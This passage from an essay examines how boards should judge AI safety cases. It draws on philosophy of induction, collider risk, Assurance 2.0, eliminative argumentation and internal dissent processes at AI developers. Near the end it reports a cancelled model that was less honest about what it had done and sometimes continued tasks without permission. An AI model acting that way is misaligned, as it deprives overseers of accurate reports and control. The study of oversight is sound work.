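Another way to stop is to set a deadline, which prevents endless review. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a framework that requires CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release but lets developers ship if it doesn't finish in time. If the deadline passes with the evaluation half done, the board has no more evidence that the model is safe than the completed tests provide. It would be better to make the developer wait by default, and let it argue that the remaining tests don't justify the delay.

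### Can a board do without induction?

The 50% figure for a team's chance of finding a flaw presumably comes from how similar teams have done before. Popper held that a theory's record doesn't indicate how it will perform in future, so a strict follower of his would have trouble using that figure. But he knew that people still have to act, and he advised them to *prefer* the best-tested theory when they have to choose, without *relying* on it, because nobody can show a theory to be true.

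Salmon (1981) objected in *Rational Prediction* that Popper's view gave him no reason for this preference. Countless theories fit everything we have observed but make different predictions about what happens next. "The safeguards will hold" and "the safeguards will hold until August and then fail" have both survived every test so far. If corroboration only describes how theories did in past tests, it gives us no reason to plan for one rather than the other.

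John Watkins, a colleague of Popper's, had replied that someone who must act on one of two theories should choose the better corroborated one, since he has "nothing else to go on". Salmon pointed out that such a person could also toss a coin or choose the theory with fewer letters. To explain why these silly methods are worse, Watkins would need a reason to expect well-tested theories to do better. Popper said he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. Salmon answered that if no method of prediction has any justification, people could defend fortune cookies in the same way.

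Miller (2007), in *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice*, blames part of the trouble on the idea that we act on the basis of theories. He thinks we use theories to rule out courses of action instead. *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010) makes a similar point about aircraft. Engineers reject a design that conflicts with the best theories of aerodynamics because choosing it would leave an unexplained discrepancy between their choice and what they think the world is like. This seems a fair description of what engineers do, but passengers need those theories to hold on their next flight, and Salmon asked why we should expect them to.

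Miller admits that much remains to be explained. In his example, aspirin clears 99% of headaches and mackerel and marmalade macaroons clear 2%, but today's headache might be one of the 2%. He suggests that insurance could explain why we take the aspirin. Insuring against the outcome that has been rarer is cheaper, so a thrifty person buys that policy and then plans as though the more common outcome will happen. Miller has grave doubts about this explanation. One problem is that the premium is low because the insurer expects past frequencies to continue, so the explanation still relies on induction by the insurer.

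Frederick (2020), in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, defends Popper's theory of knowledge by giving up Popper's advice that we should act on the best-tested theory. He agrees that such a duty makes sense only if we assume that the theory will go on succeeding. Popper also wanted scientists to try to refute their best theories, which often means acting against them. Galileo built a telescope although the most advanced optical theory of his day ruled it out, and Edison made an electric light that scientists unanimously thought impossible. Frederick concludes that we are permitted to act either on the best-tested theory or against it.

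This is consistent, and it fits the word "may" in the survival rule, but it does not help a board because it permits both release and refusal. It even seems to permit releasing a model that the best evidence suggests is dangerous, as a bold test of that evidence. Frederick could say that there are safer tests, just as he says that people who want to refute Galileo's law of falling bodies need not jump out of a tenth-storey window. But we think jumping is worse than the other tests because people who fell from windows in the past were hurt. It is hard to see how a board could compare the harms of two decisions without a similar inference from past cases, so it may as well make that inference openly and let people criticise the numbers.

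### When the calculation itself may be wrong

One criticism applies to any such number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the risk *if the calculation is sound*. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

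A report that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion gives us only *P*(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose we think there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, which is 1,000 times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, a flawed argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

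One in 1,000 is not a harsh estimate of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. An argument's flaw can be in its theory, its model of the particular case or its arithmetic. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the underlying theory and knew that the stakes were high, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected.

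#### The collider

Before the Large Hadron Collider at CERN began smashing protons together at very high energies, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the earth. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano examined this in 2008 and found no significant risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford.

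Ord and colleagues asked how unlikely disaster must be for the risk to be acceptable. For illustration, they set the limit at 1,000 expected deaths, when the earth had 6.5 billion people. The probability of disaster must then be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantial argument.

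They had a precedent for such a flaw. The safety case for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the earth. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this argument. If such collisions often destroyed planets, anyone left to consider the question would be on a planet that had been lucky. The collider had been running for five years before anyone raised this objection. Tegmark and Bostrom also answered it, using evidence about when planets formed, and put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

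The best reply to Ord and colleagues is that a flaw in an argument for safety need not be a reason to expect disaster. It may just leave us where we were before we heard the argument. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* illustrates this with Bob's chance of winning a lottery. I may have misunderstood how the lottery works, and somebody may even have fixed it, but I have no more reason to think they fixed it for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance is as small as before. Similarly, the Brookhaven argument did have a gap, and the risk turned out to be tiny anyway.

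Unlike the lottery, the collider gives us no count of tickets to use if the argument fails. But Giddings and Mangano gave several arguments. They argued first that any black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that got stuck in the earth. If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, it would either grow too slowly to matter or grow so fast that similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The later arguments address what happens if the earlier ones are wrong, so they help estimate the term that Ord and colleagues said nobody could estimate.

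Ord and colleagues praised this structure but still wanted more work before the collider ran. They seem right that nobody should have quoted 10⁻⁴⁰ as the risk, since the chance that all three arguments share a mistake must be far larger. Their claim that the risk was too high to accept is less convincing, because it depends on whether the 0.15% assumption was bold or generous, and the layered argument suggests it was generous. The collider has since run for years without harming anyone. By Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would have survived a catastrophe to report it.

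#### Does the argument forbid too much?

If tiny probabilities of enormous harm count, someone could object to anything by claiming that it might destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil, for example, has no plausible way of destroying the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two risks cancel out. They also allow that their own argument may be wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about one in ten million. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worry about tiny probabilities isn't relevant to AI at present, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny.

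For the release board, the correction matters much less than it did for the collider, because 7.9% is already a large risk. If there is a 10% chance that the board's calculation is unsound, and the risk is the original 20% if so, the overall risk rises to 9.1%. The benefit would then have to exceed 91 units instead of 79. But if a developer claims a risk of one in a million, and there is a 10% chance that its calculation is unsound and a 1% risk if so, the overall risk is about one in 1,000. The board should then spend its money on having other people redo the argument by a different method, because making the original calculation more precise won't help.

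### Taking acceptance back

So far the board has chosen between releasing the model permanently and not releasing it. It could also accept the safety case until a set date, for a limited group of users, or on condition that it withdraws the model if certain things happen.

Miller favours arrangements of this kind. He says we can tolerate many mistakes in science because we can discard a false theory, but some practical mistakes are irreversible. He therefore thinks the best practical proposals are those "whose unwanted consequences (as well as the proposals themselves)" we can eliminate. A board that checks whether it could withdraw a model can easily forget to check whether withdrawing it would undo any of the harm.

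Suppose there is an 80% chance that monitoring would reveal a flaw early enough to limit the harm to 100 units, and the developer then repairs it for 50. In the other 20% of cases, the harm is the full 1,000. The average loss from a flaw is then 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 1,000, or 320 units, so release is worthwhile if the benefit is above about 25 units instead of 79. Hiring the fourth team first would be worth only about 3 units, because it would have less harm to prevent, so the board has a good reason to decide earlier.

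Refusal is usually reversible too, since the board can refuse a model today and release it next month. That favours waiting if the board expects to learn something in the meantime and could not undo a release. If nobody runs any tests in that month, waiting only postpones the same decision.

#### Expiry

If the board accepts a model for only six weeks, the company has to make a case for continuing to run it after that. Under permanent acceptance, anyone who wants to stop the model has to make a case against a company that earns money every day it runs.

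Renewal can become a formality, however, as NASA's constraint on shuttle launches did when Mulloy waived it six times in a row. A board could guard against this by requiring new evidence for each renewal, such as a test against attacks published since the previous renewal.

#### Limited scope

If the benefit and harm of releasing a model are both proportional to the number of users, releasing it to 5% of its intended users brings 5% of each. So if the full release's expected harm outweighs its expected benefit, the same is true of the limited release, unless the board learns from it or can choose users who are less likely to cause harm.

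How much the board learns from a trial again depends on how likely the trial is to detect the flaw. A trial with 500 vetted companies could reveal that a model sends payments to the wrong people. It would probably reveal little about fraudsters, because the vetting keeps them out. If the trial goes well and the model is then opened to everyone, the board still has hardly any evidence about the flaw that worried it.

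#### Triggers

A withdrawal condition has to be measurable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) tries to turn general worries about AI and cybercrime into indicators that people can monitor, with phishing as its case study. A board might agree to withdraw a model after, say, five confirmed frauds in a week. It should fix the number before release, because afterwards the developer will have a reason to explain away each fraud.

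The board also needs a condition for resuming operation. A rule of "no flights until we know the cause" would have kept the second Comet on the ground.

A trigger based on one kind of harm can miss others. A count of frauds, for example, won't reveal that people are using the model for blackmail. The board could add a broader trigger, such as any serious harm that the developer can't explain within a week, and require logs detailed enough for outsiders to investigate. *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* mentions that aircraft carry black boxes for this purpose.

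#### When withdrawal comes too late

Withdrawing a system helps only if people can notice the harm, agree to act and switch the system off before most of the damage is done. This is often possible with fraud, because victims lose money over weeks and banks hear about it. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer allows itself a month for repairs. That is enough if an attacker needs half a year to turn the model's answers into a weapon and someone notices the answers when the model gives them. If nobody notices then, banning the attacker later won't take away the answers he has already saved.

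The time available can also shrink after release. A hospital that keeps its radiologists can stop using an AI system for reading X-rays on the day it finds a fault. If it has let most of them go, it may have to keep using the faulty system for months while it hires replacements. And if a developer publishes the model for anyone to download, it can't withdraw the copies, so the board should judge the release as permanent even if the acceptance expires in six weeks.

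## Indefeasibility as the standard in safety engineering

A board that can't undo a release would like a safety case that nothing it learns later could overturn. Philosophers call such a justification indefeasible. Bloomfield and Rushby use indefeasibility as their standard for a good safety case, although no board can confirm that a case meets it.

### Stopped clocks and a book thief

The idea of indefeasibility comes from attempts to define knowledge. On the traditional account, you know something if you believe it, it is true and your belief is justified. Gettier's 1963 counterexamples were beliefs that met all three conditions but were true only by luck. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) uses a similar example from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes it is two o'clock. It is, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours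 ago.

Safety inspectors can be lucky in the same way. Suppose an inspector accepts a hospital lift because she read in a report that the cable is sound, but the report is about the lift next door. If the cable on the lift she accepted happens to be sound too, she has a justified true belief that the lift is safe, but she doesn't know that it is.

In 1969, the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed that knowledge is *undefeated* justified true belief. Roughly, this means that no further truth would destroy your justification if you learned it. Learning that the clock has stopped would destroy Alice's justification, and learning that the report is about another lift would destroy the inspector's, so neither has knowledge.

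This definition is too strict. Suppose you see a man who looks just like Tom Grabit steal a library book, and you conclude, correctly, that Tom stole it. Unknown to you, Tom's mother has been saying that he is away and that his identical twin is in the library, but she has dementia and there is no twin. The fact that she said this is a misleading defeater, a fact that would wrongly undermine a sound belief. The letters about Donald in Harman's example are misleading defeaters too.

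One fix is to allow defeaters as long as something else defeats them, as the mother's dementia defeats her statement. But a further truth might defeat the second defeater, and Rushby notes that this seems to lead to an infinite regress. Lehrer and Paxson instead counted a truth as a defeater only if you were justified in believing it false. Alice was justified in believing that the clock was running, so the fact that it had stopped is a defeater. Tom's mother's statement is not, because you had no particular reason to think she hadn't said such a thing.

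Lehrer and Paxson's definition may be right about knowledge, but it would be a poor rule for a board. It counts a fact as a defeater only if the person was justified in believing it false. An official who had never asked about the history of the Comet's test section arguably had no justified belief that nobody had overpressured it. The overpressure might then not have defeated her justification, and she would have been better off because she hadn't asked.

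Misleading defeaters are less of a problem for a board than for a theory of knowledge. If the board hears one, it should investigate, just as a librarian who hears from Tom's mother should check her story before calling the police. Investigating takes time, but once someone has answered the objection, the safety case is as good as it was before. If the board never hears it, the board hasn't missed a real reason to doubt the system.

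### Assurance 2.0

Rushby departs from the philosophers by dropping the requirement of truth, because only an omniscient being could check whether a belief is true, and keeping indefeasibility. Many of the philosophers' examples concern badly justified beliefs that turn out to be true, while engineers want well-justified ones. A safety case meets his standard if there is no new information that would make us retract our belief in it, or, "more realistically, we cannot imagine any".

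*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) made this standard the basis of a method for writing and reviewing safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of reasoning to be deductive, so that the subclaims together guarantee the claim above them. For example, a system is guaranteed to respond within 10 milliseconds if its three parts take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds and connecting them adds no more than 1. Showing that an aircraft's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe doesn't meet this requirement, because safe parts can be dangerous in combination.

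Other engineers ask only that the subclaims strongly suggest the claim, and some think safety is too complex and uncertain for deductive arguments. Rushby rejects this weaker standard because any gap between the subclaims and the claim leaves room for a defeater. He therefore wants an argument that relies on a list of hazards to include a side-claim that the list is complete.

Claiming that a list of hazards is complete doesn't change the chance that one was missed. But the developer can no longer just add "there may be others", and a reviewer can see exactly which claim to challenge.

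Evidence is never conclusive, so Rushby asks only that its weight cross some threshold. One measure of weight he recommends, from the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is

[*P*(evidence, given claim) − *P*(evidence, given not-claim)] / [*P*(evidence, given claim) + *P*(evidence, given not-claim)].

Suppose every attack in a test fails. The board considers this result certain if the safeguards are sound and initially gives it a 10% chance if they are unsound. If the board then raises the 10% estimate to 50%, as in the example about Rowbottom's challenge, the measure drops from about 0.82 to 0.33.

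More evidence can make up for some weaknesses, such as having tested too few situations. Rushby contrasts this with what he calls "noetic" defeat, in which an error or omission undermines the evidence altogether, as when engineers test the wrong version of the software. The Comet's fatigue test had this kind of fault, and no number of extra cycles on the same section would have fixed it.

Meeting the standard doesn't make anyone certain. Let *c* be the assessors' confidence that a piece of software has no faults, and let *f* be the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does have faults. The chance that it gets through *n* flights without failing is

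*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If *c* is 0.9 and faulty software fails once in a million flights, the chance of no failure in 100 million flights is about 0.9, because faulty software would almost certainly fail at some point. Rushby cites a result that if *c* is above 0.9 and the fleet has already flown more than a tenth of its flights without a failure, the chance of no failure over the remaining flights is well above 0.9, even on the worst assumptions about *f*.

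He takes a confidence of 0.9 to mean that, of ten systems that passed the same evaluation, at most one would ever have a critical failure. But that failure would certainly be new information that changed the verdict. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) argue that people can be less than fully confident in an indefeasible argument because they have to judge whether it is indefeasible, and they may not be fully confident in that judgment.

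### Whose imagination counts?

The ideal version of the standard doesn't depend on the assessor, because whether some truth would overturn the verdict is the same for everyone. The working version, like the relativised survival rule, depends on who is trying to imagine objections, when they do it and what they regard as a serious possibility. Taken on its own, it is easiest to meet for assessors who can think of the fewest objections.

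Taken literally, the standard is also impossible to meet, because anyone can imagine a fraud investigator phoning to say that she has found a serious flaw, even if they can't imagine what the flaw is. Bloomfield and Rushby deal with this by requiring only that no *credible* doubts remain that would change the conclusion. Whether a doubt is credible depends partly on who has looked for flaws and how hard they have looked.

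They also write that a case is no longer indefeasible when there *may* be doubts nobody knows about. Such doubts are always possible, so this condition would rule out every safety case. The condition makes more sense if "may" requires a specific reason to expect unknown doubts, such as the fact that all three review teams specialise in the same kind of attack.

One practical difference between the standard and the survival rule is that the standard requires assessors to ask what they could learn that would change their minds, as well as whether they have answered the objections people have made. Suppose nobody has tested a model's safeguards in Welsh, and nobody has complained about this. The standard is useful here because an assessor who asks what she could still learn may think of Welsh and raise the objection herself.

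The other difference is that Assurance 2.0 requires a positive argument from evidence to the top claim. A claim could satisfy the survival rule merely by withstanding many attacks, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan complain about safety cases of this kind.

The relativised survival rule would give much the same verdicts as the working version of indefeasibility if its standards required a positive argument and a search for what could still change the assessors' minds. So the working version is also relative to the assessors, and the ideal is something to aim at. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) come close to conceding this in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, where they write that when an argument relies on a list of hazards, we are saying only that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe".

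They also call indefeasibility the "stopping criterion" for developers and evaluators. This criterion is risky because people who are tired or in a hurry soon run out of doubts. Rushby considers the opposite worry, that the search will never end because reviewers can keep inventing far-fetched defeaters. He replies that a good safety case will already answer most of these, so developers can dismiss them quickly. That works when developers really have answered an objection, but people can wrongly think they have, as Mulloy did before Challenger's launch.

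Some AI systems may be unable to meet this standard. Rushby says that assurance depends on designers being able to list the possibilities, which they can do for an airliner but not for a car driven on a busy freeway by software with an opaque internal structure. He suggests collecting part of the evidence while the system is running. The release board would then have to make its acceptance depend on monitoring, since it can't expect to have imagined every possibility before release.

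### From a doubt to a decision

In Assurance 2.0, a doubt stays open until the developers refute it, change the system or the argument, or record a residual risk. It can start out as vague as "something is missing here", but while it is open, every claim that depends on the doubted part, up to the top claim, counts as unsupported. Before closing it, the developers turn it into a specific defeater and gather evidence for and against the defeater.

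Bloomfield and colleagues describe an electrician who argues that a new light works because the bulb, switch and wiring are all in order. Someone objects that any of them might soon fail. The bulb turns out to be a long-lasting LED, but nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring, so the doubt remains and the top claim is still unsupported. The electrician needs to add claims about how long the light will last.

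Suppose the developer's model can make payments, and its safety case claims that the company bans fraudsters before they do serious harm. Staff posed as fraudsters on 200 accounts, and the detection system banned each account within ten minutes of the first suspicious payment.

A reviewer wonders whether the staff tested an old version of the detection system. The developers compare the version number in the logs with the one they plan to release, and the two match, which refutes the defeater. They keep the doubt and the answer on file so that the next person with the same doubt can find them.

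Another reviewer asks whether a ban keeps anyone out. The developers turn this into a more specific claim, that a banned fraudster can open a new account and carry on. Staff try it 30 times and succeed every time. The original claim is now unsupported, but it could still be true, because opening new accounts might slow fraudsters down enough to prevent serious harm. Rather than rely on that, the developers require a payment card for each account and ban the card along with the account. Staff try again with their own cards and fail all 30 times.

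The reviewer then objects that real fraudsters have stolen cards. Could the developer record this as a residual risk? Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by the risk they pose:

- A *significant* doubt is above the threshold for concern by itself, so the developers have to eliminate or mitigate it.
- A *minor* doubt is below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it.
- *Negligible* doubts stay below the threshold even together.

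Fraudsters often use stolen cards, so this doubt is significant. The developer changes the system again so that new accounts can't make payments for two weeks. A fraudster could wait, but the board might accept this as a minor residual risk if fraud records suggest that few would, and that those few could do little before the next ban. The board should first ask a fraud investigator to check the risk estimate, because the developer would like it to be low.

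Minor risks need to be counted because, as Bloomfield and Rushby remark, ten of a given kind might be acceptable when 100 would not be. They also show that the probability that the top claim is false is at most the sum of the probabilities of the residual doubts. A hundred doubts of 0.1% each could therefore leave up to a 10% chance that the claim is false. But their derivation assumes that the developers have correctly identified all the residual doubts, so the sum leaves out any objection nobody has raised, however serious it is.

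### Eliminative argumentation

Assurance 2.0 uses doubts mainly to check a positive argument. *Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, bases confidence entirely on eliminating doubts. The idea comes from the philosopher Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. In their method, eliminative argumentation, a successful test increases confidence only if it removes a reason for doubt. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, engineers have applied the method successfully to real systems, including the one that protects the Large Hadron Collider.

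If a team has identified *n* reasons to doubt a claim and eliminated *i* of them, its confidence in the claim is *i*|*n*. Goodenough and colleagues read this as "*i* out of *n*" and insist that it is not a fraction. Their example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and logs of people using the keypad show no errors. There are six doubts about this evidence:

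| Doubt | Eliminated? |
|---|---|
| The experts reviewed an out-of-date design | Yes |
| Their review process was deficient | Yes |
| The logs are inaccurate | Yes |
| There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity | Yes |
| The users were not typical | No |
| The conditions of use were not typical | No |

The score is 4|6, meaning that four of the six doubts have been eliminated. Goodenough and colleagues say the total of six isn't very interesting. They care most about the two remaining doubts, because someone can decide whether those are worth more work.

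The score depends heavily on how hard the team looked for doubts. A claim with *n* identified doubts scores 0|*n*, meaning no confidence, if none have been eliminated, and *n*|*n*, meaning total confidence, if all have. If nobody has looked for doubts, the score is 0|0, which can be read as either no confidence or total confidence.

Suppose two teams review the same system, the first for two days and the second for two months. A perfect review would raise 40 equally serious doubts.

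| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts raised | 10 | 30 |
| Doubts eliminated | 9 | 18 |
| Score | 9\|10 | 18\|30 |
| Known doubts remaining | 1 | 12 |
| Doubts not raised | 30 | 10 |
| All doubts remaining | 31 | 22 |

The first team has eliminated 90% of the doubts it raised and the second only 60%, but the second team's work leaves fewer doubts in total, including those nobody has raised. Looking at the known doubts that remain, as Goodenough and colleagues advise, makes the comparison even more misleading, because the first team has one and the second has 12. A developer could improve either figure by ending the search for doubts early.

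Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can always think of more doubts. They say that at some point we decide we have dealt with enough of them and move on, and that their method only makes this decision explicit and open to review. That is a good reason to give the board the list of doubts, because a fraud investigator can notice from the list, but not from 9|10, that none of the ten doubts is about fraud.

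### Graydon's criticisms

Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, objected that Goodenough and colleagues had changed what the score means. The score comes from L. J. Cohen, the philosopher who distinguished acceptance from belief, and he meant it as a rank. His example was the biologist Karl von Frisch, who tested whether bees can tell colours apart by checking whether they returned to sugar on blue cardboard. Von Frisch then varied the shape and smell of the food source, among other things, in case the bees were relying on those.

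Cohen put the tests for a given kind of hypothesis in order, starting with the variable most likely to expose a false hypothesis. Each later test also included all the variables from the tests before it. A hypothesis that passes the fourth test has therefore passed the first three, and has better support than a similar hypothesis that passes only the first three. The ranks don't show how much better that support is.

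By Cohen's standard, a hypothesis's rank can rise only if the hypothesis is tested in a new kind of circumstance. A fourth team of prompt writers who try the same kinds of attack as the first three would not raise the rank, but a fraud investigator might.

Goodenough and colleagues count doubts without ranking them by importance. If one of two doubts is much more serious, eliminating either gives the same score, 1|2, meaning one doubt eliminated out of two. They noticed this problem but thought weights were unnecessary, since a sensible developer wouldn't list trivial doubts just to raise the score. This relies on the developer's restraint, and it doesn't help when all the doubts matter but differ in importance, such as one about fraud costing thousands and another about fraud costing millions.

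The score also depends on how people divide up the doubts. Graydon cites an example from Goodenough and colleagues in which two ways of listing the doubts about the same claim and evidence give scores of 1|2 and 3|4. They replied that one doubt remains in both cases, and warned against comparing scores directly. The reply is fair, but scores that can't be compared are of little use to a board.

Graydon recommended that Goodenough and colleagues rename the measure and tell regulators and developers that it still needs careful study. They could do both and keep the rest of their method, since listing and investigating doubts doesn't depend on the measure. Ordinary probabilities may not be a safe replacement for it. Rushby reports that Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 methods of calculating confidence in a safety argument and got implausible results from all of them by altering the inventors'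 own examples.

### How well do reviewers find flaws?

Nancy Leveson warned in 2011 about confirmation bias in safety cases, the tendency to look for information that supports what we already think. Rushby calls it the main objection to safety cases. People who write a safety case are trying to show that the system is safe, so they may not look hard for signs that it isn't, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft.

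Rushby thinks the best protection is vigorous criticism from several reviewers with different points of view. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that outside reviewers usually come in only occasionally, and mostly late in the work. They therefore want developers to raise doubts throughout, and suggest writing a "countercase", a safety case for the claim that the system is *not* safe.

BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes a similar approach. The company, which makes software for cars and other machines, asks the engineer who prepares a safety case to argue that the system is unsafe. If she is biased towards whatever she is arguing for, the bias then helps her find problems. This is plausible, but the company is describing its own method, and an independent comparison would be better evidence. The engineer may also favour easy doubts, because she knows she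 will later have to eliminate every doubt she records, so it would be safer for someone else to choose them.

None of this establishes how many flaws reviewers catch. The NASA inspections that Briand and colleagues studied are only indirect evidence, because those inspectors were looking for defects in requirements documents, not gaps in a safety argument. Bloomfield and Rushby face a similar lack of figures when they discuss software tools that flag possible bugs. People must decide which alarms are false, and may dismiss a real one. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest collecting statistics on how reliably people do this, because the possible consequences of wrongly dismissing an alarm are very hard to work out.

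Aviation's good record is hard to interpret. Rushby wrote in 2020 that no civil aircraft had ever had a catastrophic failure attributed to software that met the industry's most demanding standard. He thought this remained true after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes because, as far as anyone knew, the software had met its requirements and the requirements were wrong. Checking software against its requirements can't reveal that kind of flaw. The standard also has 71 objectives, covering much more than review, so we can't tell from the record how much the reviewers contributed.

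Language models might find flaws that people miss. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that they were exploring ways to automate part of the work of proposing defeaters, which human developers and reviewers did at the time. A language model can propose hundreds of doubts in an hour. Judging it only by how many real flaws it finds would be misleading, because a model that objected to every step of every argument would find them all.

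Suppose a safety case has 500 steps, ten of which contain planted flaws. One language model flags eight of the flawed steps and 49 of the 490 sound steps. Another flags five of the flawed steps and ten of the sound steps.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 8 | 5 |
| False alarms | 49 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are real | 14% | 33% |
| Checking time at half an hour each | 28.5 hours | 7.5 hours |

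With the first model, engineers find three more flaws but spend 21 more hours checking. The extra time is well worth it if the system could kill people, provided that the engineers check the fifty-seventh flag as carefully as the first, which they may not do after 40 false alarms.

If researchers test a model by comparing its doubts with a list that experts have drawn up, they measure how well it reproduces the experts' doubts, but a board would most like to hear about the ones the experts missed. A well-known safety case is also a poor test, because the model may have learned the published objections to it during training. A better test would be to plant flaws in an unpublished safety case, give the case to the model and to human reviewers separately, and count the flaws that only the model found.

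## Red-team sign-off for AI systems

A test like that needs safety cases to plant flaws in, and AI developers have only recently started writing them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Frontier models are the most capable ones, and in reinforcement learning a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it thinks the complexity of AI models makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. A model now needs one safety review before employees can use it for practical work and another before public release.

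### Who objects first

According to the journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the team that wants to train the model writes the safety case. Another team member then writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the case and estimates the risk separately. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. OpenAI must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case.

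This arrangement is better than the one before Challenger's launch. One person has the job of objecting, so she needs no special courage to do it, and the leaders know that a dissent exists, whereas Jesse Moore didn't know of one. But she can't stop the run herself, and the training team only has to respond to her. Thiokol's managers responded to their engineers too, so the leaders need to read the dissent as well as the reply. The dissenter also works alongside the people she is criticising, and probably shares many of their assumptions.

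In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz would give vetoes to more people, including the board and technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. But more vetoes would also stop more sound runs. Suppose each veto-holder has a 70% chance of recognising a good objection and a 10% chance of wrongly stopping a sound run, and they judge independently. Three of them would catch about 97% of good objections and stop 27% of sound runs. Ten would catch almost every good objection but stop 65% of sound runs. That might still be worthwhile if a wrongly stopped run usually restarts a few days later.

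Mowshowitz also worries about what he calls "the enumeration pattern" in the guidelines, presumably because a list of risks leaves out any that nobody has thought of. He doubts that following every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, though he thinks it would be far better than current practice.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for deployment, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions. So the company's leaders, who want to sell the model, can overrule its safety advisers unless the board steps in.

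Objections from inside the company can still stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in its own tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes continued tasks without asking permission. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described this as a normal decision about a model that would not have been good for users. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence that internal critics could stop a model that users would have liked.

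### What became of the risk case

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed a stronger form of opposition, in which an independent team writes a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. The acceptor would then compare the two arguments. Critics of a safety case tend to start from the hazards it lists, but a team that has to show the system is dangerous can also start from hazards the safety case omits.

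Developers and reviewers have since adopted parts of this idea. OpenAI's dissent is an opposing document, but a colleague writes it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is independent of the developers, but its reviews of their risk reports mostly assess the developer's own argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closer, because it gives METR's own assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. But it was a pilot and didn't concern the release of any particular model. None of these arrangements gives an independent team the job of arguing against a release before it happens.

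### METR and the survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with this conclusion but finds that Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish it.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6's ability to work autonomously had mostly become too easy to be informative, so its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the result would have looked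 reassuring even though a 40% chance is alarming.

Five employees at first chose a different answer. Anthropic spoke to them again and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

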